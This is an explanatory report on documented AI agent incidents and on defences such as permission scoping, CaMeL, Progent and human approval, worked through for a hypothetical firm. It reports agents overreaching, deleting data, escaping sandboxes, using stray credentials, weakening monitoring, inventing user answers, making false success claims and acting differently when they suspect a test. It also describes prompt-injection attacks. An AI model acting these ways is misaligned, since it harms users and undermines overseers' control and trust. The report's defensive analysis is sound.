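*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, listed 44 cases in June 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same number after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The catalogue includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and it excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. It therefore omits most of the ordinary mistakes that agents make with records and messages while trying to do what their users want, such as entering a customer twice because a confirmation went missing.

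METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user. Both scales have four tiers, which depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt.

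Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

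The mix of cases also depends on who publishes. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it releases with its models. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to stay anonymous. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it discloses. METR chose its 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating.

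In METR's tests, 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents "routinely" deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Most office work is easier than those tasks, so agents probably cheat less often on it.

### Cyera's count of agent-caused damage

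Cyera, a company that sells data-security products, collected 7,246 records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and practitioners' reports. Cyera used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. It verified 344 incidents that mattered to businesses and concluded that in 188 of them an autonomous system had caused harm with no attacker involved.

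Those 188 cases are 2.6 per cent of the records. The records include only reports of trouble, so this percentage does not measure how often agents fail.

The published totals also conflict. Cyera gives one set of figures for real-world damage in its text and another in its chart:

| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden integrity failures, such as invented records | 23 | 29 |
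| Money lost or wasted | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Cyera counts another 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards and 22 of exposed data. Added to the 137 in the text, these make 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to two groups, but Cyera does not say so.

Some of the cases have little to do with agents that work through tools. The disrupted services include robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers. One example of exposed data is a Sears customer-service system whose records were in a publicly accessible database, which sounds like badly configured storage. The finding that deletion is the largest group is more reliable, because it appears in both the text and the chart. Cyera says that in almost all of the deletions, a coding agent had access to a shell or a code repository and could act without a confirmation step.

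Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting that December. It attributes the jump to companies letting agents act unattended, not to changes in the models. That may be right, but growth in the number of users or interested journalists would produce the same increase, and Cyera doesn't estimate how many agents were running. Cyera also has a commercial reason to find that companies need more controls, although its advice to require approval before irreversible actions doesn't depend on the exact totals.

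### Missing cases and extra ones

Public lists miss failures that nobody notices, such as an invented telephone number in a customer's record. Cyera says its collection favours public and dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercounts those that leave no trace. The count of hidden failures (23 or 29) is therefore probably much further below the true number than the count of deletions (65 or 69).

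Companies also don't report every failure. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for mandatory reporting partly because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The total includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. It is therefore a poor estimate of harm in ordinary use, but it shows that a public list of 44 cases covers only a tiny share of such incidents.

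Other biases inflate the lists. A striking story such as the PocketOS deletion produces many articles, and each can become a separate record unless somebody merges them. *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor that classifies news coverage about agents in general as an incident, with no named victim or date of harm. People may also exaggerate an agent's part in an accident, or tell a story that nobody else can check.

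These biases probably don't cancel out. Reviewers can remove duplicate and doubtful entries by reading them, as Cyera's reduction from 7,246 records to 344 suggests, but they can't add failures that nobody recorded. Public lists therefore likely understate the number of failures and overstate the share that are spectacular.

### What happens when an ordinary task goes wrong

In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell measured how agents respond to everyday faults. They asked agents to open a file, run a script or fetch something from the web, then simulated a problem such as a missing file, a refused permission or a dead link, with no attacker involved. Agents did something unsafe of medium or high severity in 64.9 per cent of 2,000 runs with a fault. In half of those cases, they didn't report it to the user.

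The failure rate depended heavily on the harness. The next table shows what agents did when a web page no longer existed. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5, with 120 runs per harness.

| Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing or scraping other web resources | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Contacting third parties | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| False or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
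| Weakening the security of a connection | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

How safe GPT-5 was depended on the harness and the kind of harm, and no harness did best on every kind. Claw Code never contacted a third party but weakened connection security most often. Codex made false or unsupported claims in two thirds of its runs, while the others hardly ever did.

The type of fault mattered just as much. When a local file was missing, Codex looked in places outside its task in 16 of 18 runs. When a web page loaded without the requested detail, at most four of 72 runs across the four harnesses showed any of the unsafe behaviours. Dead links made up 120 of the 228 faulty GPT-5 runs for each harness, so the overall percentage is weighted towards a fault that agents handled badly.

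Jha and colleagues ran into one of these failures by accident while they were setting up. An agent using GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded and read every text file in that researcher's code repositories. One file contained a well-known safety test with requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI's account checks flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

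*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* reports a 19.2 per cent rate of overstepping. Jha and colleagues found a rate of 64.9 per cent, but they broke something in every run and counted false reports and other unsafe acts as well as overstepping, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither percentage applies to a night when all the kitchen-equipment firm's tools work.

### The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent

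Anthropic has also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where an agent could reach things it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, released in June. The PocketOS agent did the same kind of thing when it used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Both percentages come from Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

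Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had already scored 3.3 per cent, so most of Mythos 5.2's improvement only matched what another Anthropic model had achieved. Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than the measured 3.1 per cent. However, Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and an agent in a well-built one would have fewer chances to misbehave.

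Failure rates depend heavily on the test, as the results for Opus 5.5 show. Mills reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in another set of experiments, where no permitted solution existed. Neither figure measures how the model behaves with a customer database.

### Rates from real work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to measuring how often failures happen in everyday use. It examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from its authors' own work. A language model judged each session, and a second model challenged every verdict of severe misbehaviour. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9 per cent contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8 per cent contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success.

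Behaviour counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions, and presented a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from.

The second model's challenges would have removed false alarms but not found cases the first model missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The study covers two kinds of misbehaviour in programming and has no rate for duplicate customers or unwanted emails. Its sessions come from different models doing different work, so it can't show which model is safest.

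In its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found a group of unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, which are single outputs from the model. A session can contain hundreds of completions, so a rate that low can still mean that about 2 per cent of sessions are affected.

### From one action to a thousand runs

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in one action out of 10,000, and a run takes 200 actions. If every action carries the same risk regardless of the others, the chance of at least one error in the run is

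1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198, or about 2 per cent.

A company with 1,000 such runs a day would have about 20 affected runs a day. The kitchen-equipment firm, with one run a night, would have about seven a year. It would have a 55 per cent chance of no affected runs in its first 30 nights, and after such a month its owner might reasonably but wrongly decide that the agents were reliable.

Checking a sample of actions would not help much. If the owner inspected ten random actions every night, she would examine 300 a month and expect to find one error in about 33 months. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, she would need to check roughly 30,000 actions and find no errors. At 200 actions a night, she would have to check every action for 150 nights.

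The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. One mistake can lead to others in the same run, as when an agent retries a damaged record thousands of times. If errors came in bursts of ten, the company with 1,000 daily runs would still average 20 errors a day, but they would fall in only two runs. Fewer customers would be affected, but each of them would face more errors.

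A fault that many runs share is more dangerous than independent errors. Suppose a supplier's update breaks a tool on one day in 50, and every run that day makes a harmful error. The average is still 20 affected runs a day. With independent errors, the daily number would rarely go above 35, and a company that planned its repair work around the average would cope well. But the broken tool causes no errors for weeks and then 1,000 in one day, which is more than the company's staff can repair before the next morning.

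### Better models against wider use

Many developers expect these failures to become less common as models improve, and there is evidence for that. The drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent happened within months. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the most severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model, from before the most effective changes to its training.

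Improvement has not been steady across the industry, though. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Jha and colleagues found that having a model think harder did not make meltdowns rarer. They also argue that more capable models find more inventive ways around obstacles, including unsafe ones.

The total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if agents are used more. While errors are rare, the number of affected runs is roughly the number of runs, times the actions in each, times the error rate per action. If the error rate falls tenfold but agents take on tasks ten times as long, about as many runs go wrong as before. Emberson estimates that agent use among OpenAI's researchers doubles about every month, which would mean a 32-fold increase in five months. Even with a 12.6-fold fall in the error rate, there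 would be about 2.5 times as many errors in total. But OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users, and Emberson measured the value of their use instead of counting actions, so the total elsewhere may well be falling.

The kitchen-equipment firm's workload is nearly fixed, so a model that makes errors a tenth as often causes it about a tenth as many failures. The total across all firms can still rise because more firms have agents.

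The firm could still lose that gain by loosening its checks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* notes that people give more capable models more autonomy and check them less. Suppose the agents make 20 harmful errors a year and the owner catches 18 before they reach a customer. If a better model makes only two but the owner stops checking, two errors a year still reach customers.

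## Limiting what agents are permitted to do

AI Village told its agents in December 2025 to stop emailing strangers, and the rule seems to have worked, at least at first. Binksmith said, in a reply that Willison reproduces, that the agents were "switching their approach completely". Willison had first thought the project should disable the email accounts instead, but the agents could have opened new ones in a browser.

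Written rules are useful, even though Replit's agent broke one and the AI Village agents soon moved on to GitHub. A rule against unsolicited contact can cover every website where an agent might write to somebody, including sites its owner has never heard of, whereas disabling an account stops only the messages sent from that account. To enforce the whole rule in software, AI Village would have had to restrict which sites the browser could open, and would have lost much of what it wanted to study.

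Software should enforce any limit that the owner can state exactly and would never want broken, such as a ban on deleting tables. Instructions suit questions of judgement, such as whether a customer would want an email about a small change. It is a mistake to rely on an instruction where a hard limit is needed. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of "always ask before deleting", which many deployments put in the prompt, where the model can fail to follow it.

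### Scoping the firm's agents

The owner of the kitchen-equipment firm can start by listing what the agents need to do on a normal night. They look up which customers are due for a check, search the web for changes, correct a few fields in the database, write to the customers concerned and leave a report. They don't need to delete a table, open the payroll folder or log in to a supplier's website.

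She then separates the permissions to read, write and send, and gives each agent only the ones it needs. The research subagents can use the web but not the database, while the database agent can change records but not send anything. Each agent also gets its own credential.

The harness issues these credentials at 2 a.m. each day, and they expire at 4 a.m. Expiry doesn't prevent a mistake at 2:30, while the agents are working, but it makes a forgotten credential much less dangerous. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless. New Business, a British business magazine, advises firms to use temporary credentials and give agents access for the shortest time they need.

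Permissions can also limit what an agent acts on and how much it changes. The database agent can change the address, telephone number and opening hours of customers on that night's list, up to 30 records in total. The database keeps the previous version of each row so that staff can undo a change. Records for new customers go into a holding area.

Finally, the harness denies anything that no rule permits, because a list of forbidden actions would fail whenever an agent found an action or wording the owner had not thought of. A missing rule blocks useful work, but that mistake is easier to notice and fix. The harness logs each refusal, and the owner decides in the morning whether to add a rule.

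The harness has to check permissions on every call. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security agencies warn about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up. In such a system, an attacker can keep using a permission that should no longer apply. Even without an attacker, if the owner withdrew a permission at 2:15, the agents could still be using it at 4:00.

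The firm's permissions change as follows.

| Agent | Can read | Can change | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: each of the eight | Every record, mailbox and file | Everything, including whole tables and backups | Email to anyone, any web request |
| After: lead agent | Names and towns of customers due for a check, and the subagents' findings | Its own notes | Requests to the other agents, a report to the owner |
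| After: research subagents | Public web pages | Nothing | Searches and page requests, but no logins or forms |
| After: database agent | Records on tonight's list | Three fields in up to 30 records, and new entries in the holding area | Nothing |
| After: email agent | Incoming mail, and the name and email address of the customer it is writing to | Its own drafts | Approved wording, to the address on the customer's record |

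### What a subagent inherits

A subagent does part of its parent's task, so it should never need more access than its parent has. Muruaga turns this into a calculation that software performs whenever one agent starts another. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources it can use (R), the kinds of action it can take (A), the classes of data it can handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). The subagent's scope combines its parent's with the one the owner has written for its role:

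S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The subagent can use only what both its own role and the lead agent's scope allow, and every prohibition in either one applies to it. If the firm's owner carelessly lists the whole customer database in a research subagent's role, but the lead agent can read only names and towns, the subagent can read no more than those.

Budgets shrink in the same way. If the whole team shares 300 tool calls and the lead agent has used 100, a new subagent starts with at most 200. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the resources an agent can reach never grow as work passes down the chain. The proof depends on counting what a subagent's parents have already used against the subagent's own budget.

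Under this rule, if the lead agent started the email agent as its subagent, the lead agent would itself need permission to send email, and would end up with every permission in the system. The harness can avoid this by starting the database and email agents separately, with their own credentials. The lead agent then sends them requests in a fixed format, such as a customer number, a field, a new value and a link to the source.

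This creates a different risk, which security engineers call a confused deputy: someone with little access persuades a program with more access to act for them. In an example from the Australian guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. At the firm, the fixed form limits what a misled lead agent could request. The agent could still ask for a wrong address, but it couldn't ask to delete a table because the form has no field for that.

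Muruaga's software also records what an agent has done. An agent may be allowed to read private documents and to send email outside the company, but if the owner has prohibited doing both, the software blocks the email once the agent has read a document. To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of undefended runs, depending on the kind of work, and in none with the checks. Destructive actions fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent.

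Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created a calendar event during a task that also involved that kind of change. The software could identify the kind of action but not whether the user wanted it. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve certain blocked actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

The method depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in another test, the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded rose from zero to 39.9 per cent. The software also starts each session with an empty history, so one of the firm's agents could read a customer's file on Monday, save it in its notes and send it on Tuesday. If an agent runs every night and keeps a memory file, the prohibition needs to still apply to data saved in that file.

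### What the new permissions stop

Few of the firm's new limits stop a failure completely without also blocking something useful.

| Change | Earlier failure it blocks | Failure it only reduces | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent edits three fields and can't delete | Deleting `customers_new` and the backups | Overwriting addresses, now at most 30 a night | Merging duplicate customers without staff |
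| Research subagents can't open the database | A subagent changing a record itself | A wrong finding that reaches the database through the lead agent | Using past orders to tell apart two restaurants with the same name |
| No logins or web forms | Using a supplier's password from an old email | Revealing customers' details in a web query, since the subagents know only names and towns | Searching a planning register through its form |
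| Approved wording, sent only to addresses on record | Writing to strangers, or sending out the customer list | A correctly worded email based on a wrong fact | Answering an unusual question, or looking for new customers |
| Credentials expire at 4 a.m. | Later use of a credential left in a file | A forgotten scheduled job, which still starts but can't open the database | Finishing a job that runs late |

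The choice of fields determines which errors can reach the database. If a research subagent confuses two restaurants and concludes that a customer has closed, the database agent can't mark the customer as closed, because that isn't one of the three fields it can edit. The next delivery still goes out, and the owner reads the claim in the morning report. A wrong new address would get through, because correcting addresses is the agent's job. At 30 records a night, an agent that copied the wrong column would damage 270 addresses in nine days.

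TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* describes the same weakness with payments. An agent that can only pay invoices can still pay the wrong account, or pay it many times, because least privilege limits what kinds of action an agent can take, not how fast or how often it takes them. Yogesh Badwe, chief security officer of the backup company Druva, told TechTarget that an agent can do "exactly what it was authorized to do" and still cause a serious incident. Spending ceilings and sending caps deal with some of these cases, but catching a wrong address requires checking it against another source.

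### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for whether an agent has too much access. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing data or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The rule builds on Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, but extends the third property from sending data out to changing it as well.

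The firm's database agent passes the trifecta test because it can't send anything, but it has all three of Meta's properties because it reads private records, changes them, and works from findings that began as text on strangers' websites. An attacker who put malicious instructions on a web page could not use the agent to steal the customer list, but might use it to corrupt the list. The firm can reduce this risk by passing the agent only correctly formatted postcodes or telephone numbers, without the surrounding text.

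Meta uses an imaginary email assistant to show how an owner can remove any one of the properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could work in a test environment with no private data, or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. The firm's email agent must read mail from anyone and needs the customers' details, so the practical choice is to restrict what it sends, as the new permissions do.

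An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might begin with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta allows this as long as no attack can get through all three stages. Hostile text the agent read earlier would still be in its context, so the owner also has to consider what damage that text could cause inside those systems.

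Meta gives no test results for the rule, so it is unknown how many fewer tasks agents would complete under it. The rule targets prompt injection, and Meta says that satisfying it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. A coding agent that reads only its company's own files and can change production systems satisfies the rule because it has only two of the properties, but it could still delete a database, as the PocketOS agent did.

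### CaMeL's separation of plans from data

In CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), the model that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions published the design in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends it.

One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads web pages and emails and extracts particular values from them. Ordinary software then runs the program and calls the tools. For one of the firm's customers, the program might be:

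```
page = search_web("Harbour Grill new address")
address = extract(page, PostalAddress)
update_record(customer=212, field="address", value=address)
```

If the page contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the instruction may fool the second model. But that model can only return an address, and the program has no step that sends email. The attacker can still supply a false address.

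To deal with false values, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call. The firm could let an address from the web be saved in a customer's record but never be used as the recipient of an email. An ordinary sandbox can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

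CaMeL's security results are very good, but it greatly reduces the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for an agent with no defence. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of attempts at the banking tasks with its policies switched on. With the policies off, it completed roughly twice as many, about the same as the researchers' own system. The strict policies therefore seem to reduce task completion far more than the separation of the two models does.

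Both comparisons come from people who built competing systems, and a developer who tuned CaMeL to a particular business would probably do better. But some of the loss is inherent in the design. A customer might email the firm to change a delivery day, cancel one oven and ask for a quote on another. The planner can't read the email, so it has to provide for such requests in advance. CaMeL's designers suggested asking the user to confirm data flows that no safe policy could allow. The system in *The LLMbda Calculus* lets a program mark values as trusted, which recovered many of the lost tasks.

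The separation is also poorly suited to agents that use ordinary software by looking at the screen. A tool called `send_email` only sends email, but a mouse click may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for everything the screen might show. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a test of computer use. An attacker still could not add a step, but a fake cookie notice could make the agent follow a branch the planner had written for real ones.

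CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. Software converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then tests the map against rules about order and completion. One of their examples, for a team that handles security alerts, is

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket))),

which means that every ticket the program opens must later be closed. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program before any tool has run.

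Rules of this kind could prevent some of the failures that happen without an attacker. The firm could require that every scheduled job include a step that cancels it, or that every safety warning come after a search of the manufacturer's recall list. The check can confirm that the program contains the search, but not that the search will find the right answer. It may also reject some safe programs, because it treats loops as if they might run any number of times.

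### Progent's rules for each call

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter between an existing agent and its tools. The filter holds a list of permitted calls, with conditions on their arguments, and blocks all others. For example, a rule might permit Slack messages only if the recipient is `alice`.

The difficulty is deciding which actions to permit. In Progent, a language model writes the list of permitted actions from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent can only search for that email. The to-do list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes permitting those actions too. But one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction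 to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might be tricked into proposing to permit that as well.

A separate program, called an SMT solver, checks whether each proposed list permits any call that the old one did not. Progent adopts the new list automatically if it permits no new calls, and otherwise requires approval. The solver can prove whether a permission is new even when the model that proposed it has been fooled, but it doesn't assess whether the permission is wise. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

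Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark. Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the improvement came from the permission lists the model wrote. When a careful person reviewed the first list and every new permission, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

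Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Later tests by others suggest that Progent lowers the completion rate by about eight or nine percentage points, much less than the adapted CaMeL did. In Ma and Schmid's runs, an agent with Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, nine fewer than an agent with no defence. Muruaga tested Progent with hand-written rules and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of office tasks, compared with 68.8 and 96.2 per cent without a defence.

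*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of writing Progent's rules, because people make errors when they write them by hand and a model that updates them can be manipulated. The solver addresses much of the manipulation problem, provided somebody reviews the new permissions. It doesn't help if the initial list of permissions is too broad, because Progent normally adopts that list without review. For example, an owner who asks an agent to "clean up the customer list" may get permissions that allow deletion.

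Ma and Schmid's own design, SecureClaw, also protects the data itself. The agent receives a reference number and a short summary in place of a private document, and trusted software substitutes the real content only when it carries out an approved action. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the approval no longer matches and the software refuses to carry out the action. In tests with teams of agents, the share of runs that leaked private data through messages between agents fell from 92.7 to 0.2 per cent. Agents using SecureClaw completed as many ordinary tasks as those using Progent.

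These tests measure only attacks, not ordinary mistakes. A rule that blocks a call will block it whether the model was tricked or confused, so the designs should prevent some mistakes too. But most mistakes in the firm's database would be permitted calls with wrong details, and a filter can catch those only if it has something to compare the details with.

### What official guidance advises

In the Australian guidance, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say organisations should never give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organisation might simplify the task or stop doing it. In a shorter summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds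 that organisations should introduce agents in stages.

The agencies give two examples of agents with overly broad permissions: a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. By this standard, the firm's old credential was unacceptable. The new permissions come much closer to meeting it, although customers' details are arguably sensitive. Checking opening hours on public websites is low-risk, but telling a restaurant whether its gas oven is safe is risky whatever permissions the agent has.

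The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing its advice. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, supports voluntary guidelines, shared technical protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. The same month, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking the public how organisations should identify agents and control their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST plans to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program use another on a person's behalf. Logs would link each action to an agent and to the person who authorised it.

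The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk on NIST's next steps. A firm that wants to limit its agents now will have to do so without a finished NIST standard.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents that have too many tools, overly broad permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. An owner has to check each of these separately. The firm's email agent, for example, doesn't need a shell tool or the permissions that come with an administrator's password. The owner also has to decide whether the agent can write to a new customer without approval.

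Industry advice is similar. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells customers that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. It says security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. The guidance is not binding on OpenAI.

### Whether narrow permissions defeat the purpose

One objection to giving agents a list of permitted actions is that people use agents because they can't plan every step in advance, and writing the list requires some of that planning. An owner who knew exactly which steps were needed could hire a programmer to write an ordinary script. Test results partly support this objection. Every design whose effect on task completion was measured completed fewer tasks in tests by either its own developers or other researchers.

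Suppose the firm's agents attempt 20 tasks a night, the new limits block 9 per cent of them, and staff need ten minutes to finish each blocked task. Staff would then spend roughly 18 minutes a day, or about 110 hours a year, finishing blocked tasks. At the error rate used earlier, about seven nights a year would include a harmful mistake. If the limits prevented all seven mistakes, they would save staff time overall only if the repairs would have averaged more than about 16 hours each. Repair times range from a few minutes for a wrong telephone number to possibly weeks for a deleted customer list.

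The owner should therefore treat the limits differently. The ban on deleting tables prevents the worst failure and barely restricts the agent's work, because no normal night requires a deletion. The ban on web forms prevents less and is more restrictive, since it blocks the planning register. After seeing the refusals in the log, she could replace it with a list of official registers where the agent may submit forms. Badwe similarly told TechTarget that human approval should depend on how serious an action is and whether it can be reversed, and that requiring approval for small, reversible actions "defeats much of the value of automation".

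Much of an agent's flexibility also comes from what it can read, and that access can often stay broad. The research subagents can search any number of public websites because they hold almost no private data and can't change a record. They can decide how to find an address. The limits apply mainly to the steps after they find it, which are much easier to list.

Writing the rules may also take less work than the objection suggests. Muruaga needed to prohibit between three and nine pairs of actions for each kind of work, including work in an office suite with 32 tools. The number depended on how many outcomes the owner wanted to prevent, not on how many tools the agent had. However, someone also has to sort the tools into kinds of action, and a mistake can let a prohibited action through. In one benchmark, two tools for exporting data were labelled as ordinary writing, so the rule against sending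 data out did not stop them.

The objection is strongest when an agent's job is to act on people or systems that nobody can name in advance. The firm's email agent can no longer contact potential new customers, because it can write only to addresses already on record. The agents could still search for recently opened restaurants and draft an email to each, and a member of staff could decide which emails to send.

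## Supervising agents while they run

With its new permissions, the kitchen-equipment firm's database agent can still save a wrong address, and its email agent can write to a customer about a change that never happened. The owner can try to catch such mistakes by approving actions in advance, watching the agents work, stopping them, or reconstructing the night's events afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents need more than a person in the loop, and treats auditing, live monitoring and steering as separate practices.

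### Approval before an action

At an approval step, the owner sees one proposed tool call, such as a command or an email. She can take as long as she likes to answer, but the work stops until she does. The check fails when she gets too many requests to read properly.

The firm's agents take about 200 actions a night. At 10 seconds each, approving them all would take 33 minutes. A company whose agents make 2,000 requests a day would need

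2,000 × 10 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours a day.

A person can read a command in ten seconds but can't find out in that time whether a restaurant has moved. At a minute each, the 2,000 requests would take 33 hours, a full working day for more than four people.

People approve almost all permission prompts. Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected some for reasons other than safety.

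Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The low overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during sessions, because testers had equally little to lose early and late.

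If two of the company's 2,000 daily requests are dangerous and a tired reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of catching each, she will miss both on about 90 per cent of days (0.95²). The company would pay for 5.6 hours of work a day and get very little protection.

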